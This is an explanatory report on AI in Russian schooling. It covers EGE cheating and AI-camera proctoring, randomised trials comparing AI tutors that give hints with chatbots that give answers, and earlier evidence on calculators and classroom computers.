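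The penalties for breaking the rules of the EGE are heavy, since violators can be barred from retaking the exam for a year and fined by a magistrate. RIA Novosti's *Музаев назвал число учеников, удаленных с ЕГЭ-2026 без права пересдачи* (2026) reported that officials removed 917 people under the one-year bar in 2026, compared with 915 in 2025, and that most of them had used communication devices or crib sheets. (An AI-generated summary at the top of that page gives the number as 217, which contradicts the headline and Muzaev's own words.) Some 700,000 people take the EGE in a typical year, so very roughly one candidate in 800 is removed.

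Most known cheating does not involve AI. St Petersburg removed 15 candidates in 2026, according to Piter.tv's *В Петербурге 15 выпускников удалили с ЕГЭ за нарушения*. Eleven had paper crib sheets, three had phones and one had smart glasses. The glasses are the most worrying for the future because they look like an ordinary object and are harder to find than a phone. A candidate elsewhere tried unsuccessfully to disguise a phone as a chocolate bar.

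The first known attempt to use AI in the EGE was an organised business. Muzaev said adults had set up a company that supplied tiny hidden earpieces, through which a specially built AI app passed information to candidates (Agranovich, *Рособрнадзор впервые зафиксировал попытку использования ИИ на ЕГЭ*, 2026). He called it an isolated case and promised to look into banning the sale of such earpieces. He also mentioned a "large number" of people that day, presumably the company's customers.

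Since 2020 a neural network has scanned video from the exam cameras for forbidden objects and behaviour. In 2026 it flagged 3,068 suspected violations involving crib sheets, communication devices or the removal of exam papers from the room. Human moderators confirmed 2,037 of them and passed them on to educational institutions, according to RIA Novosti's *Нейросеть выявила свыше трех тысяч нарушений на ЕГЭ-2026* (2026).

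Moderators therefore rejected one flag in three, a far higher share of false alarms than in either column of the essay example. These false alarms do much less harm, because a moderator can watch the recording and see whether the object is a phone or a ruler before anyone is punished. A teacher has no such direct evidence for checking a flagged essay.

Upheld flags rose to two and a half times the 2025 figure of 803, while removals barely changed. The system probably became more sensitive, since a real surge in cheating should have raised removals too. There were also more than twice as many upheld flags as removals, perhaps because one candidate can set off several flags and some violations do not end in removal. These figures exclude undetected cheating, so they show that the ban catches offenders but not what share of them.

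During China's national university entrance exam in June 2025, several technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, switched off chatbot features that could answer questions from a photograph. More than 13 million people had registered for the exam. Such a pause works because the exam hours are short and known in advance, and because a handful of companies serve most of the market. It would not work for homework, which pupils do every evening while adults use the same apps for work.

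Russia would find even the short pause difficult. The government could pressure Yandex and Sberbank during the EGE, but many pupils prefer American and Chinese chatbots, whose owners have less reason to comply. Cheats with their own app, like the company behind the earpieces, could also connect it to a model that was still running. Russia would still have to rely mostly on checks at the door and in the exam room.

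The ban that Muzaev's agency enforces in exam halls works well enough to be worth the effort. It works because it lasts only a few hours, covers a closed room, and relies on staff, cameras and severe penalties that no school could apply to a weekly essay. In lessons, a ban can work if pupils have no devices or the teacher can see their screens. At home, any pupil determined to break the ban can do so. A school that needs to know what pupils can do without AI has to watch them do at least some of the work.

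## Do pupils learn more when AI helps them than when it does the work?

Muzaev's distinction between a helper and a replacement depends on the claim that pupils learn less when AI does the work for them. If they learned as much from a chatbot's essay as from writing their own, handing it in would still be dishonest, but it would not harm their education. Researchers have tested the claim mainly with **randomised trials**, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the tool.

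The trials show fairly clearly that pupils can learn less when AI does the work. They provide much weaker evidence that pupils learn more when AI helps them than when they practise without it.

### Why a better mark can mean less learning

People remember something better if they recall it, try it and correct their mistakes than if they only read it. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short text and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the text recalled 81% of it, against 75% for those who had practised recalling it. A week later, the students who had reread it recalled 42% and the others 56%.

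The same applies to homework. Suppose a pupil has to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. She has to remember to look for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5, try 1 and 6, see that they fail, and then find 2 and 3. If a chatbot gives her the answer, she gets full marks but practises none of the steps she will need in an exam. A hint such as "try factorising" leaves most of the work to her, though she no longer has to remember which method to use. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a research review, warns that students who use chatbots to bypass the struggle of acquiring a skill may form weaker memories and reason less well.

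Marks can add to the temptation to let AI do the work. Contractor and Reyes (2026) explain this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* with a simple model of a student who divides effort between researching and writing an essay. Both activities add to the student's knowledge, and the quality of the essay depends on the writing and that knowledge. An AI tutor helps the student learn more from each hour of research. But if AI writes the essay, the quality no longer depends on the student's own writing or knowledge, so a student who wants a good mark has less reason to research or write. The student then learns less, even if the mark goes up.

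Marks that pupils earn while using a chatbot reflect both the pupil's ability and the chatbot's, so only a test without AI can show what the pupil has learned.

### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most influential school experiment, and the journal PNAS published it in 2025. Nearly a thousand Turkish pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in the autumn of 2023, according to the American public broadcaster KQED. Their teachers first reviewed a mathematics lesson they had already taught, and each class then practised in a randomly assigned way.

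Some classes used GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had no AI and used traditional resources such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. The classes had four 90-minute sessions over a semester, covering about 15% of each grade's curriculum. The pupils also took an exam without AI.

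The table compares each AI group with the pupils who had no AI. The practice figures come from the paper's 2024 draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| | Marks in practice, with the tool | Marks in the exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot (GPT Base) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint version (GPT Tutor) | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% is relative to the average mark of the pupils without AI, not a drop of 17 percentage points. If those pupils had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50.

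The hint version mainly removed the harm. Pupils more than doubled their practice marks with the hints, but PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reported that their exam results were statistically the same as those of classmates who had worked from a textbook without AI. A school that judged the tool by practice marks would have overestimated how much it helped pupils learn.

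Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The reason the hints brought no gain is less clear. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them the answers.

The trial does not isolate the effect of hints, because the two versions also differed in accuracy. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions, while GPT Base had to work them out and made more mistakes. Some of the harm may have come from wrong explanations. Today's chatbots rarely fail at school mathematics, which should reduce that part of the harm. But pupils are more tempted to copy from a chatbot that is nearly always right, so a repeat of the trial with a current model could find a smaller or larger loss.

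### When AI does the work

The Turkish pupils used AI in supervised lessons. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) provides evidence on unsupervised use. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an American mathematics platform used from grade 5 to college. They compared word problems, which a pupil could paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems built around graphs, which were harder to enter. If chatbots were harming learning, results on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT's release.

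Older students began to spend less time on the text problems when they worked unsupervised, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the research for Stanford University in November 2026. On supervised questions that checked what students had retained, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who would have got 70% of such questions right would instead get about 64%.

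This was not a randomised trial, so something else might have affected only the text problems. But general causes of falling results, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, should have affected both kinds of problem. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the finding is unfavourable to unsupervised practice on that platform. In an article published by FutureEd, an education think tank, Rismanchian worried that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science, but the data cover only mathematics.

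The study people most often cite on writing comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has received more attention than its size justifies. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 55 students and university staff, in three groups of about 18, write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Walker and colleagues report that 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote from their own essay afterwards, compared with 11% of the others. The participants were adults, and being unable to quote an essay is different from being unable to write one. Other researchers have criticised the small sample and the analysis of participants' brain activity. The results make it likely that people forget text they did not compose, but they provide little evidence on whether a pupil's writing gets worse.

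Access to an ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and those who had been allowed to use it earlier scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. Some of them broke the test's rules, which may explain about a fifth of the difference. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gap was about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

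Contractor and Reyes then used the chat logs to sort the AI users by how they had used it. They classed 61% as working with AI, mainly to get concepts explained, and 9% as having it do the work for them. Another 27% did both. Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays, but they lost this advantage a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Those who had used it as a tutor stayed ahead of the students who had worked without it from the start.

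This comes close to testing Muzaev's distinction directly, but it rests on very few people. Roughly 105 students were free to use AI and about 70% did, so 9% of the users is only six or seven students. The students also chose how to use AI, and those who delegated the essay may have cared less about the topic from the start.

The time limit also matters. Both groups spent the same time on the task, so the students with AI used the time they saved on writing to read and search for information. A pupil at home can stop early instead. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with no fixed working time, 85 Brazilian students prepared a presentation. Those using ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, and the others spent 5.8. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. This may be because they spent less time on the work, rather than because of the chatbot itself. But pupils may also spend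 less time on homework when they use AI, since saving time is the advantage of AI that Russian teenagers name most often.

### How much a helper adds

Trials use different tests, so researchers often convert their results to a common scale:

effect size = (average mark with AI − average mark without AI) / standard deviation of the marks.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely pupils' marks are spread. An effect of 0.1 SD would lift a pupil from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.3 SD to about the 62nd. Successful education programmes usually have modest effects. Contractor and Reyes note that the median effect across 747 randomised trials with standardised tests was 0.10 SD.

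The measured effect of an AI helper depends heavily on what the comparison pupils do. The strictest comparison is with pupils who do the same practice without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues made this comparison in Tennessee in March 2026 with more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8. All the pupils used a mathematics platform with videos, problems, feedback and worked solutions. The researchers randomly chose some to also have an AI tutor that guided them without giving direct answers. They also randomly chose who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. About a week later, the pupils' teachers gave them a short test.

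In the first exercise, pupils with the tutor spent about 1.6 minutes longer on a question and completed about one fewer question. But after a mistake, their next attempt was more likely to be right. On the later test, the tutor did not significantly improve results overall. The most hopeful result was that pupils with both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule did about three percentage points better than pupils with the rule alone on a question from the first exercise they had practised. This gain was only marginally significant, and they did no better on material they had not practised.

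The rule probably matters because it makes copying less useful. A pupil who gets one answer from the tutor still has to solve the next problems. But the rule did little without good help. It led pupils to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise but get only 1.2 more right, with no clear gain a week later.

A helper also adds little if pupils make little use of it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly assigned pupils in remedial mathematics sessions used Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy practice without AI. Almost all of them tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were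 bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Reported gains are larger when AI lessons are compared with ordinary schooling. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, covers a six-week after-school English programme in Edo State, Nigeria, in which pupils in the first year of senior secondary school used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They scored 0.31 SD higher than the comparison group on a pen-and-paper test. But the test covered AI and digital skills as well as English, and using a chatbot gave these pupils an advantage on those parts. The programme also gave them extra lessons. Six weeks with a good teacher and no AI might have helped too, so we cannot tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

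A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, covering 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8, tested AI in normal lessons. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons, with pupils working in pairs towards goals the teacher set. Walker and colleagues report that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with standard teaching. This is one of the most encouraging results from any school, but Google ran the trial of its own product with a partner, Fab AI, so an independent repeat would be useful.

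Comparisons with human tutors have had mixed results. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested Google's LearnLM model with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils solved 66% of new problems on later topics after help from LearnLM, 61% after help from a human tutor and 56% after fixed, pre-written hints. According to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, human tutors supervised the AI throughout and passed 76% of its messages with little or no editing. Since they did not pass the other messages so readily, we can't assume that LearnLM would have done as well alone.

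Eedi suggests in *Five things I learned* that the AI did better because it asked pupils to examine their own reasoning, while experienced tutors diagnosed and fixed mistakes as fast as they could. If so, even a human helper can take over too much of the thinking. Eedi runs the platform, so it has an interest in the result. A larger British trial will measure progress with a standardised mathematics test, according to its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026).

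Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, which appeared at the start of December 2026, describes AI teaching as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. 中国科学报's *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, covers what may be the same study, with students aged 16 and over at an English college. AI tutoring may have helped the students keep trying at hard problems, but human teachers were better at helping them master the problems and at reducing stress. The British government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils even though researchers call the evidence for them "lacking", according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026).

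The most striking success was at Harvard, where Kestin and colleagues (2025) had physics students learn one topic with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a class built around active problem-solving. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which summarises the trial, notes that these were immediate gains. The students were also adults at one of the world's most selective universities, so the results are a poor guide to what a 12-year-old would learn from the same tool.

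Using AI as a helper can also replace effort, though less obviously. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) asked 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 to study two texts. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only questioned the chatbot. Asking a chatbot to explain a difficult passage is good use by Muzaev's standard, but it doesn't require the selecting and rephrasing that note-taking does. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, so they would have been bad judges of which method to use for homework.

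Feedback on a finished draft avoids this problem because the pupil has already done the writing. Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 391 German pupils in grades 10 and 11 feedback from either their teachers or GPT-4 on their English essays. Walker and colleagues report that the two groups' revisions and later writing did not differ significantly. Equally good feedback that arrives immediately still helps a teacher with 100 essays to mark, even if pupils learn no more from it.

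### Why pooled results can mislead

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 experiments other than their own and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. That is a respectable gain, but the average mixes ordinary chatbots with purpose-built tutors, and schoolchildren with university students, so it does not predict how much any one pupil will gain from using ChatGPT.

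*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, includes studies with effects ranging from −0.40 to 1.56 SD. The highest came from a study of only 60 secondary pupils, while a study of 1,628 pupils had an effect of 0.15 SD.

Small studies can inflate an average even when every researcher is honest. With 30 pupils in each group, the standard error of the effect size is about √(2/30) ≈ 0.26, so a result must reach about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, any significant positive result from a study of that size overestimates it at least about fivefold. Journals and newspapers prefer significant results, so these overestimates are more likely to reach readers.

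Other faults can also make AI look more helpful than it is. Some studies let pupils keep using AI during the final test, so the test measures the quality of the tool. Others give the AI group extra lessons, or use a test that closely matches what that group practised. Using a new tool for a few weeks can also raise pupils' enthusiasm, which later fades. Walker and colleagues found 201 recent papers with a randomised or similar design and accepted only 32 as strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 32 tested pupils in Russian schools.

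*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, reports that neither the type of task nor the version of the AI model significantly changed the effect of AI on learning. This does not contradict Muzaev, because the meta-analysis compared kinds of task, such as solving problems and acquiring knowledge. It did not compare students who asked for hints with students who copied, so it could not have found a difference between them.

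The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on education, supports the distinction in its *Digital Education Outlook* (2026). It concludes that AI can help learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that handing tasks over to it raises performance "with no real learning gains". The report synthesises existing research, so it should not count as evidence beyond the trials it draws on. The Turkish result was worse than a lack of gains, because pupils with the ordinary chatbot ended up behind those who had never used it.

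### The pupil, the tool or the teacher

Muzaev wants adults to teach children to use AI as a helper, which assumes that a pupil's intention makes the difference. The evidence for this is plausible but mostly correlational. It includes the American undergraduates who used AI as a tutor, and a study cited by Oreopoulos and colleagues in which students in coding classes who asked a chatbot for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked for solutions did not. But students who want to understand the subject will probably ask for explanations and would probably learn more without AI too, and teachers can't make pupils want to understand just by telling them to.

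The evidence on design is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who gets which tool. The Turkish trial shows that a different version of a tool can prevent harm. But withholding answers is not always better. In Cao and colleagues (2026), 199 American college students did better when a chatbot immediately gave them the answer with an explanation than when it made them work through hints first. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) added motivational or study-strategy prompts to a chatbot for 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9, who learned no more than with standard ChatGPT. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than the kind of tool. A pupil who has never seen a method may learn more from one clear worked example than from a series of hints.

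Teachers may matter because they decide what pupils have to do with the tool. In Arizona, teachers chose the problems for Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor available to 6,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14. Barshay (2026) reported in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of the pupils used it for at least two problems a week, far more than is usual for educational software. These pupils scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But pupils were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so the gap may only reflect that keen pupils practise more.

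A teacher's presence is not enough, however. Jing Liu, who led the Arizona study, also ran a randomised trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors added the university's AI assistant to their courses, and their students became less engaged and got lower grades. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from AI that instructors had designed themselves. Tools that instructors build for a particular course may fit the work more closely, though the trials also differed in other ways.

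The successful trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone both involved teachers. Neither included a group that used the same AI without a teacher, so it is unclear whether the teacher, the chatbot or the combination produced the gain. This matters for Muzaev's advice because a Russian pupil doing homework with ChatGPT has no teacher beside them and no software that requires three correct answers in a row.

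The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that funds education research, is preparing three trials for 2027 that should help answer this question. One will compare guided AI, standard AI and no AI when pupils aged 14 and 15 revise science, then test them without AI one to two weeks later. Another will give pupils aged 13 and 14 a guided chatbot for six weeks of mathematics homework, where schools have the least control over how pupils use AI, and test them in class.

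### Which pupils gain and which lose

Nobody yet knows whether AI widens or narrows the gap between strong and weak pupils. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with better mathematics marks gained more, but a study in Taiwan found the opposite. Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 770 high-school pupils the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. The software picked each next problem for some pupils, chosen at random, while the rest followed a fixed order. Pupils whose problems were picked by the software scored 0.15 SD higher on an exam without AI, and beginners and pupils at less selective schools gained most.

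One possible explanation is that the Sierra Leonean pupils had to guide the conversation with the chatbot, which is easier for someone who already knows what they don't understand. In Taiwan the software gave pupils more guidance. Studies of ordinary chatbots also suggest that beginners are at a disadvantage. When Lehmann and colleagues (2025) gave university students unrestricted use of ChatGPT while they learned to program, the gap between students with more and less prior knowledge widened. In a small Canadian study of 24 students, beginners completed a coding task well with ChatGPT but often could not explain the solution. Walker and colleagues report that in another American trial, students who were better at questioning and checking AI learned more from it.

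Pupils can also lose out when their teachers use AI. Sungu and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 193 Turkish teachers and 2,816 pupils in grades 5 to 12, in which some teachers received an AI assistant. These teachers used it mostly to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their pupils became less motivated, and marks fell among the pupils of lower-performing teachers.

The largest gap in this research concerns younger children. Most of the recent trials tested university students, and few involved children below grade 6, who have had less time to learn to write, calculate and judge an answer without help. An undergraduate who lets a chatbot draft an essay may fail to learn one topic, but a child who does so every week could miss the practice needed to learn to write. No trial has yet followed pupils for long enough to measure that loss.

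## Did calculators and computers lower school standards?

According to RIA Novosti, Muzaev also said that many people once expected computers to lower the level of education, and that this did not happen. His comparison suggests that today's alarm about AI may be mistaken too, but only if computers really did no harm and AI is similar enough to them.

He did not mention calculators, though they are in one way the closer comparison because, like chatbots, they do a task that pupils are supposed to learn to do themselves.

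### Calculators

When pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children who used them would never learn arithmetic. Researchers tested this by teaching mathematics to some classes with calculators and to others without them, then comparing their test results. Some of the tests allowed calculators and others did not, which matters as much here as it does in trials of AI.

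*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980) reviewed 34 studies, from primary school to college. Pupils taught with calculators were better at computation, especially if they could also use them in the test, but there was little sign that they understood mathematical concepts better.

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined more than 70 studies of schoolchildren. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did as well as other pupils on pencil-and-paper tests, or better, and calculators raised marks much more when pupils could use them in the test. The exception was grade 4, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. One bad result among many comparisons could be chance, but this one is plausible because children of nine or ten are still practising the multiplication and long division that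 a calculator does for them.

Aimee Ellington, whom Dessart supervised, repeated the analysis with newer research. Her *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) combined 53 studies, and her 2003 article covered 54. Pupils got better at carrying out procedures and solving problems when they had calculators in both lessons and tests. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm to pupils' mathematical skills.

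The sceptics were therefore mostly wrong about calculators. However, these studies tested calculators in teacher-led lessons, and schools kept teaching arithmetic by hand. Many also banned calculators from some exams. In Russia, pupils still sit the mathematics EGE without a calculator, though they may use a simple one in physics and chemistry. The good record of calculators supports Muzaev's idea of technology as a helper, but it gives little support to his claim that fighting a technology is useless, because schools restricted calculators, often successfully.

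### What happened when some pupils got computers

Comparing pupils who have computers with pupils who don't is a poor test, because richer families and better-funded schools buy more computers. Studies of three government programmes avoided this problem by comparing pupils who received computers with similar pupils who did not.

In Israel, the state lottery paid for most of a programme that installed 35,000 computers in 905 schools between 1994 and 1996. Towns ranked their schools and the education ministry worked down the lists, so the schools were not chosen at random. In *New Evidence on Classroom Computers and Pupil Learning*, Angrist and Lavy (2002) compared schools that had received computers by June 1996 with others that had applied, allowing for pupils' backgrounds and the schools' earlier results.

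Grade 4 teachers who got the new computers used computers more in mathematics, and their pupils scored 0.20 to 0.24 standard deviations lower on a mathematics test, or four to five marks out of 100, where the average was 68. The differences in grade 4 Hebrew and in both subjects in grade 8 could all be due to chance. In grade 8 the new computers hardly changed how teachers taught, so an effect on marks was unlikely.

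One clear result out of four is not strong evidence of harm. But Angrist and Lavy got a similar estimate when they compared the funded schools only with schools that received computers later, which makes it less likely that the funded schools were simply worse. The grade 4 pupils had had the computers for only about nine months on average, so their teachers may still have been learning to use them.

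Romania provides evidence on computers at home, where pupils now do much of their work with AI. Its Euro 200 programme gave poor families a voucher worth €200 towards a computer. In 2008 the government had money for 35,484 of the 52,212 eligible applicants, so it ranked them by income and stopped at 62.58 lei (about $27) per family member a month. A family just below that line got a voucher and a family just above it did not, although the two were otherwise much alike. Researchers call this a **regression discontinuity design**. In simplified form,

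school grade = f(income) + β × voucher + other factors,

where f is a smooth curve linking income to grades, "voucher" is 1 below the line and 0 above it, and β is the sudden jump in grades at the line. Since nothing else should change abruptly there, β measures the effect of the voucher.

For *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (2010), Malamud and Pop-Eleches interviewed 3,354 of the families in 2009. Children in families that had won a voucher used a computer for about three hours a week more than the others. Their grades in mathematics, Romanian and English were about a third of a standard deviation lower, but they scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a test of computer skills. They also did better on a test of reasoning with patterns, though this result weakened when the researchers looked only at families very close to the income line.

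Most of the extra time went on games. About 87% of the households with a computer had games on it, while only 9% of all the households had educational software, even though the education ministry offered free lessons. Voucher winners were also less likely to read for pleasure every day, and there was weaker evidence that they did less homework.

Parents' rules about homework seemed to cut the loss in grades by about half, and the children still gained computer skills. Rules limiting computer use appeared to reduce the gain in skills without improving grades. Parents chose whether to set rules, so those who did may have helped their children in other ways too.

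Malamud and Pop-Eleches also made the naive comparison between children with and without a computer, among families who had not received a voucher. The children with a computer had better grades, so anyone who saw only those figures would have concluded that computers helped.

Peru ran a randomised trial of One Laptop per Child, an international project to supply cheap, sturdy laptops to poor children. The country bought about 900,000 of the laptops. Of 531 rural primary schools in the trial, 296 were randomly chosen to join the programme from 2009 and 235 were not. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happened over the next ten years.

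The laptops had no clear effect on grade 2 exam results in any period from 2009 to 2016, and the researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations. The laptops also didn't affect later exam results or the share of pupils who finished school or enrolled at university. The share of primary pupils who moved up to the next grade each year fell by one percentage point. Pupils became better at using these laptops, but hardly better at using ordinary computers and no better at using the internet.

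The trial is a good test of giving schools laptops, but it reveals little about teaching with them. The laptops had no internet access. The programme offered teachers a week's training, but their digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in class. Some comparison schools later got laptops too, which would have hidden part of any effect, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in laptop access was greatest.

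None of the three programmes raised school marks, and two seem to have lowered some of them. More focused uses have done better. Malamud and Pop-Eleches cite an Indian programme in which children spent two hours a week playing computer games that involved solving mathematics problems, and their mathematics scores rose. Schools may also need time to adapt. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of internet access in Peruvian schools, where grade 2 results were 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five. That study was not a randomised trial, but it is some of the best support for Muzaev's optimism, because a judgement made after one year would have underestimated the benefit.

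### What Russia's test results can show

As computers spread, Russia's average score in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, rose by 17 points in reading and 20 in mathematics and hardly changed in science, according to the Education Ministry's summary of the 2018 results.

| Russia's average PISA score | First comparable test | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 462 (2000) | 495 | 479 |
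| Mathematics | 468 (2003) | 494 | 488 |
| Science | 479 (2006) | 487 | 478 |

The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning, so the long-run gains were large, even after the fall between 2015 and 2018. Younger pupils did even better. In PIRLS, an international reading test taken at the end of primary school, Russia's score rose from 528 in 2001 to 581 in 2016. The score fell to 567 in 2021 but was still among the highest in the world.

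These figures agree with Muzaev's claim, but they do not show that computers were harmless. Soviet schools introduced a computing course in 1985, long before the first of these tests, so there is no earlier score to compare with. The government connected nearly all schools to the internet in 2006 and 2007, but a great deal else changed in the same years, including family incomes, the curriculum and, in 2009, the nationwide introduction of the EGE. In general,

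change in average score = effect of computers + effect of everything else.

A 17-point rise in the average does not by itself show whether computers helped or hurt. They could have added 5 points while other factors added 12, or taken away 10 while other factors added 27.

National averages can be misleading about the effect of technology in schools. Between 2009 and 2016, while the laptops were in use, the share of Peruvian grade 2 pupils who met the national standard in mathematics rose from 14% to 34%. But the trial found that the laptops had no effect on exam results in the schools that got them.

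The same caution applies when scores fall. Across OECD countries, average reading scores dropped by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and mathematics scores by 22 (OECD, 2026). Schools meanwhile went from six computers for every ten pupils in 2012 to nine. Together, these facts prove no more about the effect of technology than the Russian rise does. In *PISA 2025*, Schleicher (2026) suggests several likely causes of the fall in reading: screens may be displacing time for deeper reading, fewer young people read for enjoyment, and attitudes to school have changed since the pandemic.

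It is also unclear whether Russian teenagers have shared in this decline. The OECD stopped running PISA in Russia, so the country has no results for 2022 or 2025. Its PISA record ends before chatbots arrived and before most of the decline elsewhere. Rosobrnadzor responded that Russia's school system could develop without international comparisons.

### Distraction, and Sweden's return to books

Comparisons between pupils in the same country are more detailed, though they still cannot prove cause. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* (2026), which covers the 2025 PISA results, found no overall link between the number of computers per pupil and science scores. However, pupils who used devices for learning at school for up to five hours a day scored higher than both non-users and the heaviest users. Among pupils who used devices for leisure at school, scores were lower the longer they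 spent on them beyond an hour a day.

Computers can also affect pupils who aren't using them. On average, 28% of pupils said that digital devices distracted their classmates in most or every science lesson, and in most countries these pupils had lower scores. The devices may explain only part of the gap, because rowdy classes probably have more distraction and other problems too. In schools with phone bans, 27% of pupils reported this level of distraction, compared with 32% in schools with neither a ban nor rules for device use in particular subjects. Yet pupils in schools with these policies scored no better in most countries, perhaps because schools with problems are more likely to adopt them.

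Sweden, once a leader in digital schooling, has gone further. Its government set aside 685 million kronor for textbooks and teachers' guides in 2023 and 658 million in 2024, aiming to give every pupil a textbook in each subject. It also cancelled plans to make primary-school national tests digital, according to the Swedish Government's *Government investing in more reading time and less screen time* (2024). Since the summer of 2025, preschools may use only non-digital materials with children under two. The government then planned to ban phones in schools from autumn 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Sweden set to ban mobile phones in schools* (2026).

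The government's main reason was a decline in reading. It argues that young children learn to read, write and concentrate best with paper, pens and printed books, and that schools should introduce digital tools only at an age when they help. Linda Fälth, a Swedish researcher in teacher education, wrote in *Sweden goes back to basics, swapping screens for books in the classroom* (2026) that another reason was that people had begun to ask whether there had ever been good evidence for digitalising classrooms. That is a fair question after Israel and Peru, but a return to books needs evidence too.

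There is little evidence so far on the effects of Sweden's new policy. In 2022, 24% of Swedish pupils lacked basic reading skills, slightly below the European Union average of 26%. By 2025 Sweden's reading score had fallen another 21 points, compared with an average fall of 14 across the OECD. This does not show that the new policy failed, because it was aimed mainly at younger children, and the 15-year-olds who took the test had spent most of their school years under the old one. The Swedish association of educational technology companies opposes the change and warns of a shortage of digital skills, though its members sell the products that schools would stop buying.

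Even so, Sweden is a counterexample to Muzaev's account. He presents the worry about computers as one that events disproved, but Sweden's government, which has long experience of computers in schools, has decided that the worry was partly justified.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Earlier alarms were mostly wrong about calculators and partly right about home computers, so we can learn very little from the alarm about AI. Enthusiasts have a poor record too. Angrist and Lavy recall that in 1922 Thomas Edison expected films to transform schools, and in the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner promised that "teaching machines" would make learning much more efficient.

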